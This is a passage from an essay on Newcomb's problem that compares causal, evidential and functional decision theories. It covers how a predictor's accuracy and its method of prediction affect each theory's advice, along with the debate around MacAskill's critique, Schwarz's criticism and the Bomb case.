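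The causal theorist ignores the accuracy for a simple reason. Let p be the probability that the opaque box is full. Nothing the agent does now affects its contents, so she uses the same p for both acts. One box is worth 1,000,000p dollars and both boxes are worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. The difference is $1,000 whatever p is. The predictor's accuracy can help her estimate p, but p cancels out of the comparison:

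| What she expects to do | Chance that the box is full | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 99.9% | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | 0.1% | $1,000 | $2,000 |

The bottom row applies to a causal theorist who knows she will take both boxes. She agrees that she can expect only $2,000, but she thinks that taking one box would leave her with $1,000 less. The evidential theorist compares the $999,000 in the top row with the $2,000 in the bottom row.

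### Whether a perfect predictor is a different case

With a perfect predictor, the evidential theorist calculates expected payoffs of $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. Raising the predictor's accuracy from 99.9% to 100% changes each payoff by $1,000, the same amount as raising it from 99.8% to 99.9%.

In the original problem, presented by Nozick (1969) in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, the agent believes that the prediction is "almost certainly" correct. Wolpert and Benford (2010) write in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that this wording avoids the idea that the choice causes the earlier prediction, which some philosophers think a perfect predictor would require. They also report that Newcomb would have taken one box because he saw no point in fighting a godlike being.

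Some people would take both boxes against a fallible predictor but only one against an infallible one. Their rationale is that an infallible predictor rules out two of the four outcomes, those in which the forecast is wrong, and leaves only $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for two. A causal theorist who says that taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more is then comparing each possible outcome with an impossible one. In the formal language of Di Lavore and colleagues, a perfect predictor is represented by an instruction that deletes the outcomes with a wrong forecast. With an 80% predictor, those outcomes remain but have a lower weight.

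John Martin Fischer has defended an asymmetry between a predictor that never errs but could and one that could not err. He once thought that Nozick had suggested it, but Jordan Howard Sobel pointed out that Nozick never discussed how the two kinds of predictor are related. *Infallible Predictors* (Sobel 1988) and *Newcomb's perfect predictor* (Hubin and Ross 1985) both discuss perfect predictors. Sobel's later discussion covers agents who are "sure, or nearly sure" that someone has predicted whatever they will do. According to Fischer's *Critical Notice of Jordan Howard Sobel Puzzles for the Will*, Sobel thinks some problems of this kind have no rational solution, because every choice looks wrong on reflection, but that Newcomb's problem has one.

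Fischer's distinction matters because being certain that a forecast is right is different from thinking it could not have been wrong. A traveller may be certain that her train left on time and still think it would have left late if the driver had overslept. Similarly, an agent may be certain that the predictor is right about her and still think it would have been wrong if she had chosen differently. The causal argument for taking both boxes depends only on the second belief, so certainty alone gives a causal theorist no reason to switch to one box.

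Several leading causal theorists apply their argument to perfect prediction. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, cite Allan Gibbard, William Harper, David Lewis and James Joyce as holding that it is rational to defect against a perfect copy of oneself in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Lewis showed that playing it against a copy of oneself has the same structure as Newcomb's problem.

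Arif Ahmed also denies the difference, but he defends evidential decision theory. In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015), he argues that it is irrational to care whether the predictor is certain to be correct, and that people who do care are under a well-documented cognitive illusion. Psychologists have found, for example, that people often value an increase in probability from 99% to 100% more than one from 98% to 99%. If Ahmed is right, anyone who would take one box against an infallible predictor should also take one box against a predictor that is 99.9% accurate.

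*Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987) applies the case of a perfect predictor to theology. It argues that a properly constructed payoff table favours taking one box, and that this supports the view that what God foreknew depends on what people later do.

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks neither standard theory handles every case. He proposes judging an option by how likely a good outcome is in possible situations where the agent takes it and everything her decision does not causally affect is as it actually is. With a fallible predictor, there is a possible situation in which the box is full and she takes both. If error were impossible, there would be no such situation, so a proposal of this kind has to deal with infallible predictors separately.

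### Two ways to set up the probabilities

Wolpert and Benford think that the dispute has nothing to do with accuracy. They argue that the two recommendations assume different probabilistic structures. Let y be the agent's choice and g the forecast. Probability theory allows two ways to write the chance of any combination:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y), or P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g).

Two characters, Fearful and Realist, model the problem differently. Fearful assumes that the predictor sets how the forecast depends on the choice, while the agent sets how likely she is to make each choice, and so takes one box. Realist assumes that the predictor sets how likely each forecast is, while the agent sets her own choice independently of the forecast, and so takes both.

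Wolpert and Benford prove that the predictor and the agent cannot have all these powers at once. Suppose the accuracy is 99.9% and the agent takes one box half the time. She then takes one box in 999 cases out of 1,000 when the forecast was "one box", but in only one case out of 1,000 when it was "both boxes". Her choice is therefore not independent of the forecast, as Realist assumed. The same conflict arises at any accuracy above 50%, so they consider perfect prediction irrelevant to the puzzle. In their view, the puzzle is incomplete until someone says which structure applies, and then it has a single correct answer.

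Reversing the order of events makes the contrast clearer. Suppose the being acts after the agent has chosen and tries to work out what she did. Fearful assumes that the being can observe her choice accurately, while Realist assumes that she can hide it so well that the being has to guess.

The proof does not settle which structure the agent should use. The conflict in the example requires an agent who sometimes takes one box and sometimes both. If she always makes the same choice, that choice is trivially independent of the forecast. The remaining question is whether her choice determines how likely each forecast was, which evidential and causal theorists already disagreed about. Accuracy still matters somewhat, because at 50.03% even Fearful should take both boxes, although the two structures still conflict.

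### Four sources of the same error rate

A predictor can be wrong once in a thousand for quite different reasons, and the agent's doubt about the forecast changes with the reason:

| Source of the error | Logical uncertainty | Empirical uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor simulates the agent exactly, then a random device reverses the result once in 1,000 times | What her procedure outputs | Whether the device reversed the result |
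| The predictor runs a simplified copy of her procedure that is wrong on some inputs | What each program outputs, and whether they agree | None, if she knows both programs and their input |
| The predictor lacks some data about her | What her procedure outputs for each possible set of data | What the missing data are |
| The agent occasionally acts at random | What her procedure outputs | Whether her act follows that output |

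Suppose the predictor simulates the agent exactly, then reverses the result at random with probability 0.001. The reversal hardly changes the problem for someone who treats infallible prediction as special. With probability 0.999, the result is left unchanged and the forecast must match her choice, so taking one box pays $999,000 more than taking both. With probability 0.001, the forecast must be the opposite of her choice, so taking both pays $1,001,000 more. On average, taking one box pays $997,000 more. If she would take one box against an infallible simulation, she should therefore take one here too, even though this predictor is fallible.

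The expected sums are different if the errors come from random behaviour by the agent, so that the predictor simulates her decision procedure perfectly but once in a thousand times she takes the option she decided against. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) allows for such agents, since it does not require a rational agent's choices to determine her actions perfectly. If she decides on one box, she expects 0.999 × $1,000,000 + 0.001 × $1,001,000, or $1,000,001. If she decides on both, she expects 0.999 × $1,000, or $999. The forecast and the act still disagree once in a thousand times, but for someone who decides on one box, the error now brings an extra $1,000 instead of costing a million.

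The evidential theorist has to be careful about what she counts as an option. If she is sure that her procedure yields "one box", only a slip could make her take both, and a slip does not empty the box. She should therefore expect $1,001,000 if she takes both, which seems to recommend doing so. Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar trap, in which an agent will take the best action only if cosmic rays disturb its circuits. If it supposes that it takes the best action, it concludes that its circuits are damaged and would pay to have itself reset. The evidential theorist can avoid the trap in Newcomb's problem by comparing decisions instead of bodily movements. But if she is certain what she will decide, the other decision has probability zero, and probabilities conditional on it are undefined.

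An agent may have information that the predictor lacks. Suppose the predictor has her exact decision procedure but no data on whether her phone rang this morning, and a call, which one person in a thousand receives, would reverse her choice. Given the predictor's information, the chance of error is one in a thousand. But if her phone did not ring, she can be sure that the forecast matches her choice, so 99.9% is the wrong probability for her to use.

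Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, works out when an agent should take one box from a predictor that knows everything she knows about herself and more. The predictor arrives at a probability ω that she will take one box, then fills the opaque box with that probability. Let p be her own probability that she will take one box, and σ² the variance of ω from her point of view. The variance measures how far she expects the predictor's figure to differ from hers. If the small prize is r and the large one R, one box is at least as good exactly when

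r/R ≤ σ² / [p(1 − p)].

The quantities behind this rule are ordinary conditional expectations, like the evidential theorist's, although Hoang calls them counterfactual. For the usual prizes, r/R is 0.001. If p is one half, it is enough for ω to be about 1.6 percentage points above or below 50%. If ω is instead 99.95% half the time and 0.05% the other half, the contents of the box match her choice 99.9% of the time, and the right-hand side of the rule is about 0.998.

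But if the predictor has no data beyond her own, σ² is zero and she should take both boxes. For example, suppose she and the predictor are both 99.9% sure she will take only one box. The opaque box's contents will match her choice about 99.8% of the time, but that box is 99.9% likely to be full whatever she does. Hoang leaves open the more realistic case where each has data that the other lacks.

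### A theorem about an expected payoff

Exact simulation with a random reversal is the easiest of the four models to treat as mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that chooses by proof, given a list of options, a list of payoffs from best to worst, and a complete description of its situation and its own program. Starting with the best payoff, the agent checks for each option whether Peano arithmetic proves that choosing it leads to that payoff. It chooses the first option for which such a proof exists. No real computer could run this procedure, because it requires determining when no proof exists.

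Chance is a problem for such an agent. If a device may have reversed the forecast, the agent can't prove "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000". But if the chance of a reversal is known, one can write it into the description as a number and have the description compute an expected payoff. The proof then goes like this:

1. Suppose the agent's program outputs "one box".
2. The simulation runs the same program on the same input, so it also outputs "one box".
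3. With weight 0.999, the device leaves this result alone and the box holds $1,000,000. With weight 0.001, it reverses the result and the box is empty.
4. The expected payoff is therefore 0.999 × $1,000,000 + 0.001 × $0, or $999,000.

A similar proof gives $2,000 for taking both boxes. The agent checks the higher figure first, finds that taking one box leads to it, and so takes one box.

Here, 99.9% is a number in a mathematical claim, not anyone's degree of confidence in that claim, which is a theorem. Whether the real device reverses one result in a thousand is an empirical matter. If it reverses one in 500, the theorem still holds for the problem as described, but the agent faces a different problem.

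As long as arithmetic proves only truths, a misleading proof cannot lead the agent to take both boxes. In logic, an "if" statement with a false first part is true, so if the agent is in fact going to take one box, the statement "if I take both boxes, the expected payoff is $999,000" is true. But if the agent found a proof of that statement and took both boxes because of it, the first part would be true and the expected payoff would be $2,000, so arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. Soares and Fallenstein report a result of this kind for agents that use the procedure on themselves, but the result does not hold when the procedure evaluates a different program. Their example is a program that always outputs "Low". Arithmetic proves that it never outputs "Med", and therefore also proves that if it outputs "Med", it gets the best payoff.

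The theorem also depends on describing the reversal as chance. Suppose the device gets its results from a pseudorandom generator, and the description includes the generator and its seed. An agent with unlimited time can then prove whether today's forecast was reversed, so it never uses the figure of 99.9%. On 999 days out of 1,000, it proves that taking one box pays $1,000,000, so it takes one. On the remaining day, it proves that taking one box pays nothing and taking both pays $1,001,000, so it takes both.

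### Why a simplified copy is harder

Now suppose the predictor runs a shorter program that agrees with the agent's procedure in 999 situations out of 1,000. Both programs are deterministic, so the description contains the shorter program's code rather than a 0.999 probability that the two agree.

An agent that chooses by proof may be able to work out the shorter program's output before it decides. It can then prove that the opaque box is full if the output was "one box", or empty if the output was "both boxes". Either way, it takes both boxes to get the extra $1,000, so if the shorter program usually predicts this agent correctly, the opaque box will usually be empty. The agent can't do the same with an exact simulation, because working out the simulation's output amounts to finishing its own decision.

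Extra computing power therefore harms the agent. Soares and Fallenstein describe another case, from a game by Vladimir Slepnev. A person and an agent that can simulate her each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

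An agent without time to run the shorter program has to estimate its output. The record makes her 99.9% sure that it agrees with her procedure, but to compare her options she needs both the probability that the shorter program outputs "one box" if her procedure does and the probability that it outputs "one box" if her procedure outputs "both boxes". Her procedure gives only one of these answers in this situation, so one of the probabilities depends on a false supposition about mathematics. The record shows how often the programs agree on outputs they actually give, but not what the shorter program would output if hers gave a different answer here.

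For example, her procedure might have twenty steps, of which the shorter program runs the first nineteen. The last step changes the answer in one situation out of a thousand. Suppose her procedure yields "one box" and she asks what would happen if it yielded "both boxes". If she imagines a change in an early step, which the shorter program shares, the forecast changes too, and taking one box is better by $999,000. If she imagines the last step reversing the answer, the forecast stays the same, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000. A record of 999 correct forecasts in 1,000 is compatible with either way of imagining the change.

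Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate imperfect prediction with an example of two calculators, in which a cosmic ray might hit one calculator or an observer might misread it. These faults are random, like those of a device that randomly reverses the result of an exact simulation, so they don't show how closely a simplified copy depends on the original. Soares and Fallenstein raise that question for agents who act on imperfect models of one another, and say that a general answer seems difficult. William MacAskill objects that functional decision theory lets too much depend on such details of the predictor.

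### Supposing the wrong output

If a procedure yields "one box" and someone supposes it yields "both boxes", ordinary logic lets her conclude anything. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic that supposition breaks and how breaking them would affect other programs, though they are not sure these questions are meaningful.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They note that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They also suggest that an agent needs to work out only how a forecast of her choice would change if her procedure had a different output. The comparison with mathematicians is helpful while the agent is undecided, because she doesn't yet know which supposition is false either. But a mathematician can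 drop a supposition once she has refuted it, whereas the agent needs a correct value for the option she rejects, because otherwise she may reject the wrong one.

Yudkowsky and Soares show that she can't avoid the impossibility by asking what would happen if she used a different decision procedure. That supposition is consistent, but the predictor examined the procedure she actually has. For the forecast to match her imagined choice, she would still have to suppose that the predictor's calculation about her actual procedure came out differently, which is the original difficulty.

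They therefore assume that the functional theorist already has a graph showing how each output would affect everything else. They say that finding such graphs is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and it remains unsolved.

### Where to put chance in the graph

*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair 2023, first published in 2013) explains why these graphs need mathematical facts as well as physical causes. In its example, Mayan engineers and Chinese mapmakers who have never been in contact each build a calculating machine and multiply the same two six-digit numbers. An ordinary causal graph has no arrow between the machines, so even after we see that the third digit on the Chinese machine is odd, the graph gives a probability of one half that the third digit on the Mayan machine is even. If both machines work, the correct probability is close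 to zero. Adding a shared physical cause doesn't solve the problem, because the graph treats the outputs as independent again once we know how each machine is built. Altair, following Yudkowsky, adds a logical node, which stands for the product itself and has an arrow to each machine.

If the predictor simulates the agent exactly but its forecast is sometimes reversed at random, the graph has a logical node for the output of the agent's procedure, with arrows to her act and to the simulation, and a separate chance node that affects the forecast. Soares and Fallenstein draw such a graph for an opponent who copies the agent 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. If the agent herself sometimes slips, the chance node affects her act instead. If the predictor errs because it lacks some fact, the graph needs an ordinary node for that fact. If the predictor runs a simplified copy of the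 agent's procedure, the graph needs a second logical node, and there is no general rule for connecting it to the first. Altair lists recognising similar calculations and assigning probabilities to their connections as open problems.

He ends by asking, more generally, where a graph should treat a cause as chance and where as logical uncertainty, since in a deterministic universe every probability could be regarded as uncertainty about what the laws of physics imply. Determinism alone would not make all uncertainty logical. To calculate how a tossed coin lands, an agent needs the laws and also the exact state of the coin and the air, which she can learn only by observation. If a pseudorandom generator with known code decides the reversals, she has to observe only the seed and can calculate the rest.

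## Two predictors with the same record, one that simulates and one that uses statistics

Suppose two predictors in Newcomb's problem have each been right about 999 people in 1,000. The first runs an exact simulation of each person's decision procedure, but a random fault reverses one result in 1,000. The second knows only each person's nationality, in a crowd that is half Scottish and half English. It predicts that every Scot will take one box and every English person will take both. It is usually right because 999 in 1,000 of the Scots take one box and the same proportion of the English take both.

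The second predictor is a stronger version of an example in William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), where Scots only tend to take one box and the English only tend to take both. Someone who saw only the two records could not tell the predictors apart. But the first predictor works out what this person's procedure outputs, which is a mathematical question, while the second relies on how other people have behaved, without calculating anything about her reasoning.

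### What each theory advises

A functional decision theorist needs to know whether the forecast is linked to her choice by what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function, so both would behave differently if its output were different. Causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe in Paris who copies down whatever a calculator shows would have written a different number if the calculator had shown a different number. A coincidental match is not subjunctive dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris instead would not have changed the colour of the calculator in Tokyo.

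When a functional theorist imagines her procedure giving a different output, she changes only what depends on that output in this way. The simulator's forecast changes with it, so she takes one box. The second predictor bases its forecast on her nationality, which on the most natural reading is the same whatever her procedure outputs. That forecast therefore stays fixed, and she takes both boxes for the extra $1,000.

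Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this distinction with the smoking lesion, a standard puzzle. In its imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. Causal and functional theorists smoke if they enjoy it, because abstaining would not remove a lesion. On the standard account, an evidential theorist abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

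Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish this puzzle from Newcomb's problem by asking whether a causal theorist would want to commit to a choice in advance. The same test distinguishes the two predictors. Before the simulator runs, she would commit to taking one box if she could, because this would raise the chance of a full box from 0.1% to 99.9%. She would have no reason to commit before the statistical predictor checks her nationality.

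Once either predictor has made its forecast, causal decision theorists take both boxes, because the agent's choice now cannot affect a finished simulation or the agent's nationality.

For an evidential theorist, the answer depends on what she knows about herself. If she knows that she is Scottish and that the predictor used nothing else, she can be sure that the box is full. Her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in it, so she takes both boxes. But suppose she was adopted and doesn't know where she was born. Then it is 99.9% likely that she is Scottish if she takes one box, and 99.9% likely that she is English if she takes both. She expects $999,000 from one box and $2,000 from both, as she does with the simulator.

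| Predictor | Causal theorist | Evidential theorist | Functional theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates her procedure | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Uses nationality, and she doesn't know hers | Both boxes | One box | Both boxes |
| Uses nationality, and she knows hers | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes |

Only the functional theorist treats the first two cases differently. The forecasts are equally reliable and she is equally ignorant of both, so her reason must be how each predictor made its forecast.

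### Rich one-boxers and rich Scots

MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory. A predictor could use a person's past choices, or paint the transparent box her favourite colour so that she will struggle to leave it behind. He argues that most ways of predicting people don't involve anything like running their algorithm, so a functional theorist would take both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem. But the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on whether the predictor ran a simulation.

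In comments on the critique, Demski replies that Yudkowsky and Soares don't have to favor taking one box in every such case, and that when the predictor's methods are as weak as those in MacAskill's examples, it isn't clear that anyone should. Vaniver suggests asking whether the predictor uses features that the agent controls through her decision. If it uses her nationality, she can't improve the forecast by giving up $1,000.

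This reply is convincing, but it means functional theorists can no longer use the popular argument that people who take one box end up rich. The same is true with the nationality predictor, where 99.9% of people who take one box find a million dollars in it. A functional theorist has to answer that these people are rich because they are Scottish, and that a Scot who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000. A causal theorist says something similar about everyone who faces the simulator.

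The two predictors do differ in how accurate they would remain if people understood how they worked. In June 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog revived the dispute over functional decision theory (FDT) by publishing a case against it. A reply from July, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, points out that Scots who understood the nationality predictor would start taking both boxes. In the example here, the predictor would then be wrong about every Scot, and its accuracy would fall to about 50%. The simulator would still be right 99.9% of the time if people changed their minds before it ran, because it would simulate their new reasoning.

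### When a statistic depends on reasoning

Nationality can also carry information about how people reason. Demski imagines that 10% of Scots grew up with a certain fairy tale, which is partly why one of them takes both boxes. If her reasoning had led her to take one box, the reasoning of the others who grew up with the tale might have led them to do the same, and the national statistics would have been different. He adds that a 10% shift might be too small to change the forecast.

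Suppose an English agent shares such a tale with 10% of English people, and the predictor forecasts whatever most English people do. In the example with 99.9% accuracy, that 10% would be too small a group to change the forecast. If they had all taken one box, 89.9% of English people would still have taken both. But if only 55% had taken both to begin with, the share would have dropped to 45%, and the predictor would have forecast one box for the agent and everyone else in England.

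With these prizes, a functional theorist does better on average by taking one box if there is more than about one chance in a thousand that the forecast follows her reasoning. She can therefore take both boxes from the nationality predictor only if she is very confident that national habits don't reflect reasoning like hers. The "natural reading" of the example assumes that they don't.

The same arithmetic helps with MacAskill's objection that no sharp line separates a statistical regularity from a prediction. He imagines a physical condition that makes people inclined to take one box and also causes money to appear in the opaque box. Functional theorists take both boxes in this case. Then he supposes that another agent checks who has the condition and puts money in their opaque boxes. He expects functional theorists to switch to one box because somebody is now making predictions, and he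 finds it arbitrary that this should matter.

Vaniver denies that functional theorists would switch, because the condition doesn't depend on the agent's decision in either version. *The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate 5* also rejects this step of MacAskill's argument. The nationality predictor supports both replies, since functional theorists still take both boxes even though it makes predictions.

MacAskill's second sequence is harder to dismiss. He gradually complicates the physical condition until it becomes a predictor that models the agent. At some point, a tiny physical change must switch the right choice from both boxes to one. Vaniver answers that small changes often switch decisions. If one of two hotels raises its price a cent at a time, a traveller will at some point switch to the other. Demski says that this also happens in causal decision theory. If a coin decides which of two causal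 structures an agent faces, a slight change in the coin's bias can reverse the causal theorist's choice.

These replies work if dependence comes in degrees. If the chance that the forecast follows the agent's reasoning rises smoothly along the sequence, she switches to one-boxing when it reaches about one in a thousand, where the two choices are equally good. But if a process either runs her algorithm or doesn't, a tiny change could take one-boxing from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to $997,000 better. A traveller choosing between hotels never faces such a jump. An agent who is unsure which processes run her algorithm can still change her mind gradually, but her uncertainty doesn't explain why there should be a sharp line between those that do and those that don't.

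According to *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, the right choice can switch more than once as predictors improve. An agent facing a perceptive human who goes by instinct should usually take both boxes, because she can't reliably convey that she would take one. She should take one box against a full simulator, but if she is clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation, she should take one box there and both in reality.

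### Whether two machines run the same algorithm

Subjunctive dependence assumes that there is a fact about which function a physical system computes. MacAskill denies this, using the example of an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. For 2 + 2, the foreign calculator displays "−4". It may compute the sum and then reverse the sign, or it may run the same algorithm as the first, with a minus sign meaning "positive" in that country. MacAskill thinks that nothing about the machines themselves determines which description is right. If so, nothing determines whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm, or whether a functional decision theorist should take one box.

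He adds that, on most theories of computation, a physical process can run many algorithms at once. If part of the American economy happened to match the agent's procedure under a suitable interpretation, she would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice.

One commenter replies that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a relabelling turns one into the other. In symbols, two functions f and g are isomorphic if some fixed relabellings r of the inputs and s of the outputs satisfy s(f(x)) = g(r(x)) for every input x. For the calculators, r changes nothing and s reverses the sign. In the same way, an agent who says "one box" and a simulation that prints "une boîte" have made the same choice. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* builds a decision rule on this idea. An agent who follows the rule does what a causal theorist would do unless she finds an isomorphism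 between her own choices and some other process, has good grounds for believing in it, and can use it to get a better result. Nobody has found a usable isomorphism between a person's brain and the economy, so she ignores the economy.

This rule doesn't require one true description of each machine, but it does need some limit on relabelling. Otherwise, a coin that landed heads could be made to match any single decision, for example by deciding afterwards that heads means "one box". The relabelling has to be fixed before anyone knows the outputs and work for many possible inputs. Reversing the sign passes this test because one short rule covers every sum.

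Checking for an isomorphism also takes more than a record of correct forecasts. The July reply considers a predictor that looks for a gene with a 99.9% correlation with taking both boxes, and recommends taking both. An agent would need to have seen the gene change with people's decisions to conclude otherwise. A similar test would distinguish the two predictors here. Persuading some Scots to take both boxes, before any forecast was made, would change the simulator's forecasts but not the nationality predictor's. A record of 999 correct forecasts in 1,000, covering different people who each reasoned in their usual way, doesn't include such a test.

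Demski admits that identifying algorithms is a serious difficulty, and that a good theory should not imply that every process runs countless algorithms. But he thinks philosophers need facts about computation, for example to say whether an organism is suffering. This gives people who share his view of the mind a reason to look for such facts, though it doesn't show that the facts exist.

### Schwarz's criticism

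Even if the predictor certainly runs the agent's algorithm, it is still hard to suppose that the algorithm gives a different output from the one it actually gives. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says we have no good model of how to suppose something mathematically impossible. By ordinary logic, supposing that functional decision theory recommends two boxes, when it actually recommends one, would imply that the opaque box is empty, that it holds a million dollars, and that it contains a round square.

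An agent might block these inferences by remaining certain of elementary arithmetic while supposing the false output. But elementary arithmetic implies that the output is not the one she supposes, so she would be certain of some premises while denying what follows from them. Her degrees of belief would no longer be probabilities in the ordinary sense. Schwarz also asks whether an agent who supposes that her procedure gives a different answer to Newcomb's problem may assume that its answers to all other problems stay the same. If not, she might choose badly in one problem because of benefits in another.

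He wonders why the theory needs an impossible supposition. An agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who takes one box, which is possible even if it's false. That seems enough to separate the two predictors. If she had been that kind of person, the simulator would have found out, but her nationality would have been the same. However, Yudkowsky and Soares also want the supposition to change what a distant twin does, and supposing something about herself alone would not obviously do that.

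In Schwarz's example Procreation, this wider link leads to a choice that makes the agent miserable. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. His father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man might never have existed. So under the theory, he should have children. He and his father are linked only because they used the same decision procedure, which a functional decision theorist treats like a simulation, even though the father never predicted anything about him.

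Yudkowsky and Soares say that causal theorists also have to imagine impossibilities, since they imagine an agent acting differently while her decision procedure stays the same. Schwarz answers that a causal theorist who imagines the agent taking one box can also imagine her procedure choosing one box. Demski at first took the opposite view, arguing that physics is mathematics, so suppositions about physical events are suppositions about mathematics. Another commenter objected that one can change the state of a physical model without changing any mathematics, and Demski withdrew the argument.

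### A bomb and a forecast that has visibly failed

In MacAskill's example Bomb, unlike in either version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see the forecast. She faces two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her and put the bomb in Left only if it forecast that she would take Right. It errs once in a trillion trillion (10^24) predictions. It left a note saying that it had forecast Right, which is why the bomb is in Left. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will predict her choices again.

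Causal and evidential theorists pay the $100. According to MacAskill, a functional theorist takes Left, because if her procedure yielded Left, the simulation would have too, there would be no bomb, and she would save $100. MacAskill thinks this breaks a basic rule he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that someone who is certain of her situation and of what each act will bring should choose the act with the best result.

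One commenter pointed out that the example doesn't say what the simulated agent sees. If she sees no bomb, she will take Left. The real agent, who does see one, can then tell that the predictor made an error, and even an updateless agent would take Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) fixes this by specifying that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left.

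That version lets us compare two plans made before anyone looks in the boxes. Let e be the error rate and L the dollar loss from burning. Someone who plans to take Left even if she sees a bomb will find one with probability e, so she expects to lose eL. Someone who plans to take Right if she sees a bomb will find one with probability 1 − e and pay $100, so she expects to lose 100(1 − e). If there is no bomb, both take Left and pay nothing. Planning to take Left even if there is a bomb is therefore better only when L is less than 100(1 − e)/e.

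| Error rate | Planning to take Left is better if burning is less bad than losing |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $99,900 |
| 1 in a million | about $100 million |
| 1 in a trillion trillion | about $10^26 |

If the error rate in Bomb were one in a thousand, almost everyone should plan to pay, and a functional theorist would too. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, an accuracy just above 50.05% is enough for her to take one box. Bomb is a counterexample only because its stated error rate is so tiny. One commenter compares the plan to pressing a button that pays $100 but carries a one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of burning to death. He thinks most people would refuse because they misjudge tiny risks. He suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Even with an error rate of one in a thousand, planning to take Left would then cost $1 on average, while planning to take Right would cost $99.90.

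### Judging the plan or the act

These sums show that taking Left can be the better plan. The two sides dispute whether an agent should carry it out once she sees the bomb. Demski compares MacAskill's objection to complaining about a good bet after losing it. Schwarz takes MacAskill's side in a similar case, where someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. A policy of refusing would have made the blackmail less likely, but she has already been blackmailed. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

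Defenders of functional decision theory reply that Guaranteed Payoffs also leads to bad decisions elsewhere. In a problem based on the philosopher Derek Parfit's work, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and will rescue her only if he believes she will pay him $1,000 in town. He detects lies with 99% accuracy. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, people who would pay lose $10,990 on average, and people who would refuse lose $990,000. Yet under Guaranteed Payoffs, she should not pay once she is safely in town.

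This example helps the functional theorist less than it may seem to. Someone who pays the driver is paying for a rescue she received. In Bomb, the person who burns has gained nothing from her plan, which would have benefited her if the predictor had been right. Vaniver's example of a bet lies between the two. A predictor offers someone $2 if she calls a coin toss correctly and asks her for $1 if she doesn't, but it will pay only if it predicts that she would pay too. Being willing to pay earns 50 cents on average, but someone who has just lost the toss has received nothing. One can accept that people should pay the driver, and even pay after losing the bet, without accepting that they should burn in Bomb.

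MacAskill prefers to assess acts and characters separately. The best kind of person to be might be one who keeps her promises, even if breaking one would sometimes be the best act. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* reaches a similar conclusion from the other side of the debate. It compares Bomb to a case in which a criminal encrypts a company's data only if he predicts that it will pay a ransom. Refusing to pay is a good policy, but it has a bad outcome on the rare occasions when he is wrong. In the paper's view, the word "rational" doesn't settle whether to judge the policy or the individual refusal.

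### Why the forecast has to be evidence

Bomb also depends on treating the forecast as fallible. If she takes Left, the predictor was wrong. Suppose the note instead contained a proof that her procedure outputs Right when she sees a bomb. If she took Left anyway, people would conclude that the proof contained a mistake, that it described a slightly different procedure, or that her body had not carried out her procedure's output, because a theorem can't be false.

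So if the note states a theorem about her, and she does what her procedure outputs, she will take Right and won't burn. An agent whose procedure outputs Left would never receive such a note. Demski similarly says that one can set up Bomb only with a predictor that sometimes fails, or by asking about a logically impossible decision. Unless the problem asks about an impossible decision, then, the note has to be a fallible report about a mathematical fact.

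When the functional theorist imagines her procedure yielding Left, she therefore imagines a forecast of Left, which is odd because she is holding a note that says Right. If she is firmly set on taking Left, she can also infer from the note that the prediction has failed.

Another commenter thinks she should conclude instead that somebody has misinformed her about the predictor. No record of successes could establish an error rate of one in a trillion trillion, and even if a theorem did, she would have to be sure that it applied to this machine. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the note came from a fraud who predicts nothing and puts a bomb in Left half the time. If she was going to take Left and then finds a bomb there, she should think a fraud about 500 quadrillion times as likely as a genuine error. The possibility of fraud also affects what she should plan beforehand, because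 planning to take Left then carries a one-in-two-million risk of burning. It is the better plan only if burning is less bad than losing about $200 million.

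## A bet on a digit of pi, and the line between computing and observing

In Bomb, keeping to a good plan hurts the agent only if the predictor has made an extremely rare mistake, whereas in counterfactual mugging it costs her money half the time, even if the predictor never errs.

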